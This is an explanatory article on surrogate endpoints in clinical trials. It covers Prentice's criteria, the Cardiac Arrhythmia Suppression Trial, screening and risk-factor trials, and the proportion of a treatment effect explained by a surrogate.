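# Surrogate endpoints: Prentice's criteria and why a proxy outcome can mislead about the true effect

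## What a surrogate endpoint is and why trials use one

A surrogate endpoint is an outcome that a clinical trial measures in place of the outcome that matters to the patient. A cancer trial may record whether tumours shrink instead of how long patients survive, which takes years to observe. An HIV trial may count a type of white blood cell instead of cases of AIDS. The substitution saves time and money, but a treatment can improve the surrogate and do nothing for the patient, or even do harm. The formal study of this problem dates largely from 1989, when the biostatistician Ross Prentice published a definition of a surrogate and criteria for checking one.

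### Terms and notation

The standard American vocabulary comes from the FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the US drug regulator and the National Institutes of Health. An endpoint, in this glossary, is a precisely defined variable that investigators analyse statistically to answer a research question. A clinical outcome describes how a person "feels, functions or survives". A biomarker is a measured characteristic, such as blood pressure or the amount of virus in the blood, that indicates a biological process or a response to treatment; by definition it does not measure how anyone feels, functions or survives. A surrogate endpoint stands in for a direct measure of those things, on the strength of scientific evidence that it predicts benefit or harm. (US regulators also sort surrogates by how good that evidence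 is.)

The true endpoint is the outcome that the surrogate replaces, such as death, a fracture or loss of sight. Most surrogates are biomarkers, but some are earlier measurements of the outcome patients care about. In *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, Buyse and Molenberghs (1998) analyzed a trial in macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys sight. Their true endpoint was the loss of at least three lines on an eye chart after one year, and their candidate surrogate was the loss of at least two lines after six months.

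They write T for the true endpoint, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment, with Z = 1 for patients who receive it and Z = 0 for the control group. In a randomised trial, chance decides each patient's Z. The treatment effect on T is the difference that the treatment makes to the average of T, which the trial estimates by comparing the two groups:

effect on T = average of T when Z = 1, minus average of T when Z = 0.

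The treatment effect on S has the same form. Random assignment guards against confounding, the distortion that arises when a third factor influences both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors chose who received a drug, they might give it to their sicker patients, and the drug would then look worse than it is. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything except the treatment.

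Randomisation protects the estimated effects of Z on S and of Z on T from confounding, but it does not protect the relation between S and T, because patients are not randomly assigned their blood pressure or tumour size. Patients with high and low values of S may differ in other ways that also affect T.

The true outcome T is conditionally independent of treatment Z given the surrogate S if, among people with the same value of S, the distribution of T is the same in both treatment groups. For example, suppose a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure, and no hidden trait influences both blood pressure and stroke. If a doctor already knows a patient's blood pressure during treatment, knowing whether the patient took the drug doesn't help predict a stroke.

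### Why trials use surrogates

Trials most often use surrogate endpoints to save time. In many chronic diseases, doctors most want to improve survival, but a trial may need years of follow-up to detect a change in it. Buyse and Molenberghs list the substitutes investigators have used: recurrence after surgery for early cancer, tumour shrinkage in advanced cancer, and counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that HIV destroys. The AIDS epidemic considerably increased the pressure to use surrogates, because patients were dying while trials ran and an early drug, zidovudine, had given impressive first results. Surrogates can also be more convenient. A blood test is cheaper than a long follow-up, less invasive than a biopsy, and easy to repeat.

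Sometimes the true endpoint is also harder to interpret than the surrogate. A patient whose tumour grows will usually move on to another drug, which makes it harder to tell how the first one affected survival. Other patients die of something unrelated before the disease can run its course.

Then there is the number of patients. A trial usually tests a null hypothesis, the assumption that the treatment has no effect, and rejects it if the data would be very surprising under that assumption. The trial must be large enough to have a good chance of rejecting the null hypothesis when the treatment does work. For an event that happens to a proportion p₀ of control patients and p₁ of treated patients, a common approximation for the number needed in each group is

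n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when the treatment does nothing, and the 0.84 to an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. If 4 per cent of control patients die within a year and a drug reduces this to 3 per cent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0675 / 0.0001, or about 5,300 patients in each group. If a surrogate event happens to 40 per cent of control patients and the drug reduces this to 30 per cent, also a cut of one quarter, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 350 patients in each group.

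So the surrogate trial is fifteen times smaller. Both trials need a few hundred events (roughly 370 deaths in one, 245 surrogate events in the other), but deaths are rarer, so it takes thousands of patients to observe enough of them. For some questions the large trial isn't feasible. Alonso, Molenberghs and colleagues (2004), in *Prentice’s Approach and the Meta-Analytic Paradigm*, accept that a surrogate will sometimes be the only reasonable choice when the true endpoint is rare or distant in time. But the trial with 700 patients shows only that the drug changes S. Any conclusion about deaths depends on an assumption about how S and T are connected. A large American trial tested one such assumption in the late 1980s.

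### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many people who survive a heart attack go on to have ventricular premature beats, extra beats that start in the heart's lower chambers ahead of the normal rhythm. Patients often don't notice them, but doctors took them seriously because survivors with more than ten an hour had a death rate four times higher. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) cites this figure in its opening lines. Many of the deaths were sudden, and cardiologists presumed that a fatal rhythm disturbance caused them. Several drugs could suppress the extra beats, so it seemed to follow that the drugs would prevent sudden deaths.

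A badly damaged heart might produce both the extra beats and the death, which would make the beats only a symptom. Epidemiologists had examined this possibility, and complex premature beats appeared to add to the risk of sudden death independently of the severity of the damage, according to *Cardiac Arrhythmia Pilot Study (CAPS)*, CDEK's registry entry for the trial's pilot study. But Echt and colleagues note that earlier trials, most of them small, had failed to show that antiarrhythmic drugs reduced sudden death over the long term.

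Doctors had adopted the drugs ahead of the evidence. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989), an editorial written shortly after the first results, describes two of them, encainide and flecainide, as already approved, vigorously marketed and widely used. Their manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the belief directly. In the notation above, Z was an antiarrhythmic drug or a placebo, S was the frequency of premature beats on a portable heart recorder, and T was death, with sudden cardiac death as the primary outcome. The trial's sponsor, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), describes the entry criteria in *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*. Patients had to have at least six premature beats an hour on a recording of 18 hours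 or more, some weakening of the heart's pumping, and mild symptoms or none.

Before randomisation, patients entered an open-label phase, in which both doctor and patient knew what the patient was taking. Doctors looked for a drug that the patient tolerated and that reduced premature beats on the recording by at least 80 per cent and short runs of rapid beats by at least 90 per cent. Only patients who met both thresholds went forward. CAST's *Preliminary report* (1989) states that, as of 30 March 1989, 1,727 of the 2,309 patients recruited (75 per cent) had responded and entered the randomised phase. These patients were randomly assigned to active drug or placebo, with 1,455 in the comparison of encainide or flecainide with placebo and 272 in the comparison of a third drug, moricizine, with placebo.

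This design made the test about as favourable to the hypothesis as possible. The investigators randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. If suppression prevented sudden death, it should have done so in these patients.

On 11 April 1989 the trial's safety monitoring committee reviewed the interim data, after patients had spent an average of ten months on drug or placebo. By then, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The investigators stopped the encainide and flecainide part of the trial later that month. Echt and colleagues published the fuller count two years later.

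| Outcome | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo | Ratio of risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 report: deaths from any cause | 56 of 730 (7.7%) | 22 of 725 (3.0%) | 2.5 |
| 1989 report: arrhythmic deaths and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 of 730 (4.5%) | 9 of 725 (1.2%) | 3.6 |
| 1991 report: deaths from any cause | 63 of 755 (8.3%) | 26 of 743 (3.5%) | 2.4 |
| 1991 report: arrhythmic | 43 | 16 | 2.6 |
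| 1991 report: cardiac, not arrhythmic | 17 | 5 | 3.3 |
| 1991 report: not cardiac | 3 | 5 | 0.6 |

The ratios for 1991 are simple division. For the 1989 figures, the *Preliminary report* gives 95 per cent confidence intervals of 1.6 to 4.5 around the 2.5 and 1.7 to 8.5 around the 3.6, so the harm is clear but its size is uncertain. The "deaths" also appear to include cardiac arrests that patients survived. Pink Sheet, a trade newsletter, quoted the chairman of the trial's steering committee describing the 56 and 22 as "deaths or non-fatal cardiac arrests". *Prevalence, characteristics and significance of ventricular premature complexes and ventricular tachycardia detected* (Denes, Gillis and colleagues, 1991) likewise describes the 63 and 26 as deaths and resuscitated arrests combined.

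Later accounts often inflate the result. Buyse and Molenberghs, and later Alonso and colleagues, describe a more than threefold increase in overall mortality. The trial's own reports give an increase of about two and a half times for overall mortality, and more than threefold only for arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests.

Non-fatal problems such as fainting, heart failure, angina and repeat heart attacks were about equally common on the drugs and on placebo, so a doctor following a few dozen patients would have had little reason to suspect harm. Maloney suggested that the drugs might turn harmless extra beats into a lethal rhythm, or make the heart more prone to one when its blood supply failed, but the mechanism was still unknown in 1991. NHLBI records that the investigators continued with moricizine alone and again stopped early because of excess deaths and cardiac arrests.

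### Predicting patients and predicting effects

Epidemiologists had found that S predicts T among patients, meaning that people with more premature beats die sooner. Doctors took this as an answer to a different question, whether the treatment effect on S predicts the treatment effect on T. For these drugs, that question is whether reducing the beats also reduces deaths.

A made-up example shows how much a drug's effect on a surrogate can differ from its effect on the true endpoint. Suppose that half of all survivors have badly scarred hearts and a 10 per cent risk of death within a year, while the other half have a 2 per cent risk. Frequent premature beats occur in 80 per cent of the scarred group and 20 per cent of the rest. Patients with frequent beats then have an 8.4 per cent risk of death, against 3.6 per cent for everyone else, so the beats (S) are a useful predictor of death (T).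 If the scarring causes both the beats and the deaths, a drug that eliminates every premature beat but doesn't change the scarring leaves the overall death rate at 6 per cent. If the drug also occasionally provokes fatal rhythms, the death rate rises even though the recordings still show no premature beats.

The epidemiologists had adjusted for heart damage, but statistical adjustment only accounts for damage that someone has measured. In CAST and its continuation, 1,778 patients whose abnormal beats were easy to suppress with a drug had fewer arrhythmic deaths than 1,173 whose beats were harder to suppress, with a relative risk of 0.59. Adjusting for heart function, medical history and other known differences moved the ratio only to 0.66. Without a placebo group, a cardiologist could have seen the responders outlive the others and credited the drug. But these responders were at lower risk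 to begin with, and encainide and flecainide raised their death rate.

The link between S and T among patients was less stable than it had looked. Denes and colleagues analysed recordings from the 1,498 patients in the encainide and flecainide comparison and found that deaths and cardiac arrests rose with the frequency of premature beats in the drug group but not in the placebo group. This suggests that the relation between S and T can depend on the treatment a patient is taking. It is weak evidence that the older association was wrong, because the placebo group had only 26 events and the investigators had selected patients whose premature beats could be suppressed.

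According to Alonso and colleagues, a good surrogate should show both individual-level and trial-level association. Individual-level association is how well a person's S predicts that person's T, given the treatment received. Trial-level association is how well treatment effects on S predict effects on T across many trials. A single trial such as CAST provides only one pair of effects. That pair was enough to refute the belief that suppressing the beats with these drugs would save these patients, but the *Preliminary report* left open whether the result applied to anyone else.

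Alonso and colleagues point out that a surrogate may also be poor at the individual level and still very promising at the trial level. For instance, a noisy blood test may poorly predict any one patient's outcome, but most of the noise cancels out when results are averaged over several hundred patients, and a shift in that average may track the treatment effect on T quite closely.

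## Prentice's definition and his criteria

Before 1989, statisticians usually defined a surrogate by its connection with the true endpoint among patients. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, Prentice (1989) quotes three such definitions from papers published alongside his own. Ellenberg and Hamilton, writing about cancer, wanted a more easily measured endpoint that was "sufficiently well correlated" with the endpoint of interest. Hillis and Seigel, writing about eye disease, asked only that the surrogate be related in some way to the variable that investigators could not conveniently observe. Wittes, Lakatos and Probstfield, writing about heart disease, called any endpoint a surrogate if investigators measured it in place of the true one. All three groups added that there should be a biological reason for the connection, and premature heartbeats would have met both conditions.

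Prentice proposed that S is a surrogate for T if a test of the null hypothesis that treatment has no effect on S is also a valid test of the null hypothesis that it has no effect on T. His paper appeared in April 1989, the month the CAST investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide, but he had submitted it in December 1987.

### What the definition requires

Buyse and Molenberghs write the definition as

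f(S | Z) = f(S) if and only if f(T | Z) = f(T).

Here f(S) is the distribution of the surrogate among all the patients in a trial, and f(S | Z) is its distribution within one treatment group. If the two are equal, both groups have the same mix of surrogate values, so the treatment has no effect on S. The right-hand side is the same condition for T.

The words "if and only if" have two implications. If the treatment doesn't change S, it doesn't change T either, so a trial that correctly finds no effect on the surrogate hasn't missed an effect on the patient. And if the treatment doesn't change T, it doesn't change S, so a real effect on the surrogate implies a real effect on the patient. A company that seeks approval for a drug based on its effect on S relies on the second implication. Without it, a drug that does nothing for patients could pass a test on S almost every time, even though the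 test is supposed to have a false-positive rate of only 5 per cent.

Neither promise concerns the size of the effect. Prentice considered requiring quantitative information about T, but decided that a purely qualitative link would be "much more readily applied". To predict how many deaths a drug prevents, investigators need to know how much the risk of death changes with each change in S. To test whether the drug has any effect, they only need no effect on one endpoint to correspond to no effect on the other. The drawback is that S can satisfy the definition even if a drug changes it greatly but prevents only one death in ten thousand patients.

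Buyse and Molenberghs also note that the definition is hard to check directly. Taken literally, it requires many independent experiments in which the tests on S and T either both reject the null hypothesis or both fail to. They think this relies too heavily on hypothesis tests. Two tests can give different results just because one is based on more events. A trial just large enough to detect an effect on a common surrogate event would usually fail to detect one on deaths, even if the drug reduced both by the same proportion.

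### Deriving the criteria

Prentice therefore looked for conditions that investigators could examine in data from a single trial. In his derivation, T is the time until an event such as death, and S is the whole history of a measurement up to that time. *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases* (Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin, 1992) repeats the argument for an outcome that either happens (T = 1) or doesn't (T = 0), which makes the logic easier to follow.

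The risk of the outcome in a treatment group is an average of the risks at each value of the surrogate, weighted by how many patients have that value:

P(T = 1 | Z) = Σ P(T = 1 | S = s, Z) × P(S = s | Z),

where Σ means adding up over every value s that the surrogate can take. (For a continuous surrogate such as blood pressure, an integral replaces the sum.) Suppose 40 per cent of control patients have a bad surrogate result and a 30 per cent risk of death, and the other 60 per cent have a good result and a 10 per cent risk. The overall risk is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 18 per cent.

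This equation holds for any treatment and any surrogate. Z appears in it twice, because a treatment can change the overall risk in two ways. It can change how many patients have each surrogate value, or it can change the risk of patients who have a given value. The fourth criterion rules out the latter:

P(T = 1 | S, Z) = P(T = 1 | S).

In words, patients with the same surrogate value have the same risk whichever treatment they received. The equation then becomes

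P(T = 1 | Z) = Σ P(T = 1 | S = s) × P(S = s | Z).

Now suppose that the treatment has no effect on the surrogate, so that P(S = s | Z) = P(S = s) for every s. Substituting this gives

P(T = 1 | Z) = Σ P(T = 1 | S = s) × P(S = s) = P(T = 1).

The right-hand side no longer contains Z, so the treatment has no effect on T, which establishes the first promise. Any effect on T must therefore come with an effect on S. Prentice calls such a surrogate fully sensitive to differences in the true endpoint. A drug that provokes fatal heart rhythms in patients whose recordings look normal violates the fourth criterion, because treated patients die more often than untreated patients with equally normal recordings.

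The second promise needs more. Imagine a useless drug that turns urine orange. If S is the colour of the urine, the drug has an enormous effect on S and none on T. The fourth criterion still holds, because neither the colour nor the drug makes any difference to the risk of death. To exclude such cases, Prentice required S to be prognostic, meaning that patients with different surrogate values have different risks:

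P(T = 1 | S) ≠ P(T = 1).

For a surrogate with only two values, these conditions are enough. If the fourth criterion holds, the treatment effect on T is a product:

effect on T = [P(T = 1 | S = 1) − P(T = 1 | S = 0)] × effect on S.

In the example above, a bad surrogate result adds 20 percentage points to the risk of death. A treatment that reduces bad results from 40 to 30 per cent of patients therefore lowers the risk of death by 0.20 × 0.10, or 2 points, from 18 to 16 per cent. A product is zero only if one of its factors is zero, so if S is prognostic and the treatment changes S, the treatment must also change T.

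When a surrogate can take three or more values, a treatment can lower risk by moving some patients to better values and raise it by moving others to worse ones. Prentice excluded treatments for which these two effects exactly cancel. He thought this exclusion would usually be harmless, but that anyone relying on it would have to justify it from knowledge of how risk depends on the surrogate.

### The four operational criteria

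Most later work uses the list that Buyse and Molenberghs give:

1. The treatment affects the true endpoint: f(T | Z) ≠ f(T).
2. The treatment affects the surrogate: f(S | Z) ≠ f(S).
3. The surrogate predicts the true endpoint: f(T | S) ≠ f(T).
4. Given the surrogate, the true endpoint no longer depends on treatment: f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

Accounts differ on the number of criteria. Prentice called only the last two "operational criteria" and stated the rule against cancelling effects separately. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of statistical methods for evaluating surrogates, lists three criteria, including that rule. Buyse and Molenberghs instead require the treatment to have visible effects on both T and S in the trial used for validation.

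Their example is a macular degeneration trial with 103 patients on placebo and 87 on interferon. By six months, 37 per cent of the placebo group and 54 per cent of the interferon group had lost at least two lines on the eye chart (S). By one year, 38 and 54 per cent had lost at least three (T). So the treatment affected both endpoints, making patients' sight worse. The early loss also predicted the later one, since 80 per cent of patients with the early loss went on to lose at least three lines, against 17 per cent of the others.

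The fourth criterion requires comparing patients with the same surrogate result. Among those without the early loss, 14 per cent of the placebo group and 23 per cent of the interferon group had lost three lines by one year. Among those with it, the figures were 79 and 81 per cent. The remaining differences are not statistically significant, but the trial is too small to prove that the risks are equal.

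Requiring an effect on T makes the list awkward to use, because investigators must first demonstrate the effect that the surrogate was meant to save them from measuring. Buyse and Molenberghs acknowledge this problem and suggest that relaxing the requirement may be better. But a trial of a treatment that doesn't work provides little information about a surrogate. In *Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation with Causal Mediation* (2026), Hoefen, Flanders and colleagues applied several versions of Prentice's criteria to a trial of solanezumab, an Alzheimer's drug, with the amount of amyloid protein in the brain as S and cognitive decline as T. The drug had shown no benefit, and they estimated that its effect through amyloid was close to zero. The confidence interval for that estimate was up to 17 times wider under some reasonable choices of measures and adjustments than under others.

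### When effects on the surrogate cancel out

Buyse and Molenberghs state that their four criteria are necessary and sufficient for validating a surrogate with two values, but not for a more complicated one. They show this with an artificial trial of 1,000 patients in which the surrogate has three levels.

| Level of S | Risk of T at that level | Control patients | Treated patients | Control events | Treated events |
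|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50 | 150 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 | 50% | 300 | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| 2 | 80% | 150 | 250 | 120 | 200 |
| All | 56% | 500 | 500 | 280 | 280 |

The surrogate is strongly prognostic, since the risk of the event rises from 20 to 80 per cent across its levels. The fourth criterion holds exactly, because treated and control patients have the same risk at each level. The treatment has a large effect on S, tripling the number of patients at the safest level. Yet 56 per cent of patients in each group have the event, so the treatment has no effect on T.

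The treatment moves 100 patients from the middle level down to level 0, where their risk is 30 points lower, and another 100 up to level 2, where it is 30 points higher. These changes cancel out, so the overall risk stays the same. Someone who knew only that S had changed, and that S captured everything the treatment did, would wrongly conclude that the treatment must have changed T.

Only the requirement that treatment affect the true endpoint is not met here. An investigator with the full table would notice this immediately, but a later trial that records only S would have no data on deaths.

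Replacing the three levels with two doesn't fix the surrogate. Suppose the investigators record only whether a patient reaches level 0, as a cancer trial might record only complete responses. The response rate is then 10 per cent in the control group and 30 per cent in the treated group. But among patients who don't respond, 60 per cent of controls and 71 per cent of treated patients have the event, because a larger share of the treated non-responders are at level 2. The two-level surrogate therefore fails the fourth criterion, which the three-level one satisfied.

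A better remedy is to compare the groups on the risk implied by their surrogate values. In the table, each step up in S adds the same 30 points of risk, so comparing the average level of S is enough, and that average is 1.2 in both groups. A test of averages would correctly show no difference, while a test for any difference in distribution would decisively reject the null hypothesis. Prentice's rule against cancelling effects amounts to the same comparison, because it requires the treatment to change the average risk implied by S. But investigators can't calculate that average unless they already know the risk at each level of S, and the definition was meant to avoid the need for such quantitative knowledge.

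Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but a near cancellation would be almost as misleading. If ten of the treated patients moved from level 2 back to level 1, the treatment would prevent three events among 500 patients. The surrogate would then meet the definition, but a highly significant change in S would correspond to a benefit of less than one percentage point.

### Breast screening and the meaning of "advanced"

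Prentice's most detailed example concerns mammography, or X-ray screening for breast cancer. A screening trial must follow many women for many years to show a difference in deaths, and the US National Cancer Institute had asked for proposals for surrogates that would give an answer sooner. Some of Prentice's colleagues in Seattle were studying whether a diagnosis of "advanced" breast cancer could stand in for death from the disease. As an illustration, he suggested counting a cancer as advanced if the tumour was at least 2 centimetres across and had spread, for instance to the lymph nodes.

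Here Z is the screening programme, T is death from breast cancer, and S records whether a woman has yet had a diagnosis of advanced cancer. Under the fourth criterion, the death rate from breast cancer must be the same with and without screening, both among women who have not had such a diagnosis and among women who have. To meet this condition among women without the diagnosis, "advanced" must be defined broadly enough that the cancers left out carry almost no risk of death. Among women with the diagnosis, the definition must be strict enough that an advanced cancer is equally dangerous with and without screening.

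These demands conflict. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 women in each group develop breast cancer. Small tumours never kill, medium ones kill 20 per cent of patients and large ones kill 60 per cent. Without screening, doctors find 10 small, 40 medium and 50 large tumours, and 38 women die. With screening, they find 70 small, 20 medium and 10 large tumours, and 10 women die.

If "advanced" includes both medium and large tumours, none of the women outside the category die in either group. But among women with advanced cancer, 42 per cent of the unscreened die, compared with 33 per cent of the screened, whose tumours are more often medium. If "advanced" includes only large tumours, 60 per cent of women with advanced cancer die in both groups, but among the remaining women, eight die without screening and four die with it.

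Under either definition, a programme could save lives without changing the number of advanced cancers. This would happen under the broad definition if the programme found large tumours while they were still medium, and under the strict one if it found medium tumours while they were still small.

Recording all three sizes would solve this problem, because the risk at each size is the same in both groups. Prentice expected that such a yes-or-no surrogate might not be enough, and suggested recording both any diagnosis of breast cancer and any disease that remained or returned after a full course of treatment. But effects can cancel out when a surrogate has more than two values, and he noted that it would also require new statistical methods.

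Prentice thought two further conditions were natural in this setting. An advanced cancer should increase the risk of dying from breast cancer at every stage of follow-up, and any additional loss of women from follow-up for the surrogate should occur at the same rate in both groups. If these conditions and the fourth criterion hold, applying the standard methods for comparing survival times to the time until an advanced cancer gives a valid test of whether deaths differ between the groups.

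If a dataset contained both endpoints, investigators could check for a remaining effect of screening separately among women with and without an advanced cancer. Prentice thought they would usually need biological arguments as well. According to Begg and Leung's *On the use of surrogate end points in randomized trials*, Day and Duffy later used his criterion to design a trial comparing screening schedules. Their design replaced deaths as the endpoint with features of each cancer at diagnosis that predict death, which would make follow-up much shorter.

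### A surrogate for a particular treatment

Prentice's definition applies to the surrogate (S), the true endpoint (T) and the treatments being compared (Z) together, so blood pressure can be called a surrogate for heart disease only for a particular comparison of treatments. Prentice thought that blood pressure might serve in a comparison of drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not in a comparison of drugs that lower cholesterol. Likewise, a record of how much people smoke might be a surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of anti-smoking education, but it would be useless in a trial of a pill meant to prevent lung cancer in people who continue to smoke.

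Buyse and Molenberghs make an exception when S and T are the same endpoint in different units, so that one can be calculated exactly from the other. S is then a surrogate for T whatever the treatment. Otherwise, whether S is a surrogate depends on how the treatment works, and in particular on whether it can affect T other than through S.

In cancer trials, tumour shrinkage can't capture a drug's whole effect on survival if the drug also has life-threatening side effects or acts on cancer cells elsewhere in the body. Counting only tumours that disappear completely also misses partial shrinkage, which one drug may produce more often than another. The return of cancer after surgery is a poor surrogate if the cancer tends to return in a more dangerous part of the body under one treatment. Prentice suggested that investigators could often deal with this problem by recording where the cancer came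 back and how dangerous it was.

The criterion can also require strong assumptions about biology that nobody has observed. One of Prentice's colleagues was running a trial of folate, a vitamin, in women with dysplasia, abnormal cells on the cervix that can develop into cancer. To conclude from a reduction in dysplasia that folate prevents cervical cancer, the investigators would have to argue that dysplasia of a given severity carries the same risk of cancer whether or not a woman takes folate. That means assuming that folate doesn't affect how often an abnormal cell becomes cancerous or how fast cancerous cells multiply.

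By contrast, deaths in the first two years of a trial are a surrogate for deaths over the whole trial as long as death rates after two years don't depend on the treatment. This assumption is easy to state, but it could still fail, for instance if a drug's harmful effects took five years to appear.

Prentice did not think that investigators would have to validate a surrogate again for every treatment. For example, a definition of advanced cancer that had proved suitable for comparing standard mammography with no screening might also be suitable for other mammography schedules. Freedman and colleagues similarly allow a surrogate validated for one exposure to be used for others thought to affect the disease through the same pathway. Using a surrogate this way requires assumptions about how the new treatment works, and those assumptions have sometimes been wrong.

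### Prentice's pessimism and the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial

Near the end of his paper, Prentice wrote that he was "somewhat pessimistic" about the potential of surrogates as he had defined them. The fourth criterion requires S to have exactly the same relationship to T under every treatment compared, and he doubted that many measurements would meet this standard. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for trial planners, describes his criteria as conceptually important but of limited use in practice.

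His example was the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, which tested whether reducing several known risk factors would prevent deaths from coronary heart disease. The investigators randomly assigned 12,866 high-risk men aged 35 to 57 to a treatment programme or their usual medical care. The programme combined drug treatment for high blood pressure, counselling for smokers and dietary advice to lower cholesterol. Over an average of seven years, all three risk factors fell further in the programme group. But the trial's research group (1982) reported in *Multiple risk factor intervention trial. Risk factor changes and mortality results* that there were 17.9 coronary deaths per 1,000 men in the programme group and 19.3 in the usual-care group, a difference that was not statistically significant. Deaths from all causes were slightly more common in the programme group, at 41.2 per 1,000 against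 40.4.

Prentice suggested that a reduced risk factor may take years to produce its full benefit, and that the benefit may never make up for the earlier damage. For example, two men may have the same blood pressure today, but one has had it for twenty years and the other reached it last month with drugs. If the treated man's arteries are in worse condition, he has a higher risk of a heart attack. Treated men would then tend to have a higher risk than untreated men at the same value of S, so the fourth criterion would fail even though the drugs were doing some good.

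Part of this problem disappears if investigators compare men who also began the trial with the same blood pressure. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (2026) builds this into the criterion by requiring T to be independent of treatment among people with the same surrogate value and baseline characteristics. Adjusting for baseline characteristics doesn't help if the treatment also affects T by a route that bypasses S.

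The research group thought such a route most likely explained their result. They suspected that the programme had reduced deaths among some men by lowering cholesterol and discouraging smoking, while the blood pressure drugs had harmed some of the men with high blood pressure. They also considered that the programme might have worked but that the trial had failed to detect it.

Later analyses give this last possibility more weight than Prentice did. The usual-care group had reduced its risk factors too, and fewer men died than the designers had expected. *Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial Revisited* (Stamler, Neaton and colleagues, 2012) reports 116 coronary deaths in the programme group and 125 in the usual-care group. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two death rates ran from 0.72 to 1.20, so the result is compatible with either a worthwhile benefit or some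 harm.

To obtain more events, the researchers combined coronary deaths with non-fatal heart attacks, heart failure and coronary surgery. On this measure, 520 men in the programme group had an event, against 602 in the usual-care group, a risk about 14 per cent lower. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers chose the combination after the trial had ended, and the men and their doctors knew who was in the programme. The trial's designers had left non-fatal heart attacks out of the main endpoint because they feared that investigators might detect these differently in the two groups. After an average of 27 years, death rates in the two groups did not differ significantly, although the programme had stopped after about seven.

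Some evidence supports a delayed benefit. The American College of Cardiology's *Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial* (2010) notes that by 10.5 years the trend in deaths had reversed among men in the programme with high blood pressure. It lists a time lag as one possible reason, but another is that the investigators had changed the rules for prescribing diuretics, a type of blood pressure drug, to these men. The reversal therefore fits Prentice's explanation and the suspicion about the drugs equally well.

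The trial is thus weaker evidence against these risk factors as surrogates than Prentice's use of it implies. It compared total deaths between the groups, while the fourth criterion concerns men with the same risk factors, and it had too few deaths to exclude the benefit that the risk factors predicted. Its results for individual diseases are harder to reconcile with a single surrogate. Stamler and colleagues estimated from earlier research that the difference in blood pressure between the groups should have reduced deaths from stroke by 24 per cent and deaths from heart failure by 15 per cent. Heart failure was much rarer in the programme group, with 3 cases against 20, but strokes were slightly more common, with 49 against 41. These numbers are small, so the differences may be due to chance. If they are real, blood pressure predicted the programme's benefit for heart failure but not its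 effect on stroke, even though the men and the treatment were the same.

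## Measuring how much of the effect a surrogate explains

To check the fourth criterion, investigators adjust for S, meaning they estimate the treatment effect on T among patients with the same surrogate value. If a clear effect remains, the criterion is false. If no significant effect remains, the criterion may be true, or the trial may be too small to detect the remaining effect, as a trial of twenty patients almost always would be.

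Freedman and colleagues split the check into two steps. They first test whether the treatment effect on T differs between levels of S. If a drug lowered the risk of death among patients with a bad surrogate result and raised it by as much among those with a good one, the average adjusted effect could be zero even though the criterion fails at both levels. If the effect doesn't appear to differ, they estimate one adjusted effect for all patients and test whether it is zero. Pooling the levels makes a remaining effect easier to detect, but either test can only provide evidence against the surrogate.

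### The cholestyramine trial

Their example was a trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol, in 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol and no symptoms of heart disease. The men took the drug or a placebo for an average of 7.4 years. S was a man's cholesterol after one year, and T was a heart attack or death from coronary heart disease after that.

| Cholesterol at one year (mg/dl) | Events on placebo | Events on cholestyramine |
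|---|---|---|
| Under 180 | 0 of 7 (0%) | 9 of 106 (8.5%) |
| 180 to 230 | 8 of 91 (8.8%) | 34 of 675 (5.0%) |
| 230 to 280 | 78 of 1,069 (7.3%) | 54 of 742 (7.3%) |
| 280 to 330 | 64 of 636 (10.1%) | 23 of 304 (7.6%) |
| Over 330 | 18 of 115 (15.7%) | 10 of 61 (16.4%) |
| All | 168 of 1,918 (8.8%) | 130 of 1,888 (6.9%) |

The drug had a large effect on S. Cholesterol was below 230 in 41 per cent of the men taking it, against 5 per cent of those on placebo. The drug also reduced coronary events. If the fourth criterion held, the two percentages in each row would be equal apart from chance. Some rows differ, but the test for a varying treatment effect showed no evidence that the differences were more than chance.

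Freedman and colleagues measured the treatment effect as a log odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of men who had one divided by the number who didn't. The odds in the cholestyramine group were 0.77 times those in the placebo group, and the natural logarithm of 0.77 is -0.261. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate, was 0.122, so the effect was barely statistically significant. After they adjusted for cholesterol, the estimate shrank to -0.131, with a standard error of 0.134, and was no longer significant.

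Cholesterol therefore passes the test. But the 95 per cent confidence interval for the adjusted effect runs from about -0.39 to 0.13, which includes both zero, as the fourth criterion requires, and the full original effect of -0.261.

Instead of asking only whether the adjusted effect is zero, Freedman and colleagues proposed to estimate how much of the effect disappears. This is the proportion explained:

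PE = 1 − (adjusted effect on T) / (unadjusted effect on T).

A PE of 0 means that adjusting for S leaves the treatment effect unchanged, and a PE of 1 means that no effect remains after adjustment. One suggestion was that investigators could accept a surrogate if the lower confidence limit for PE was above a chosen value, such as 0.5 or 0.75.

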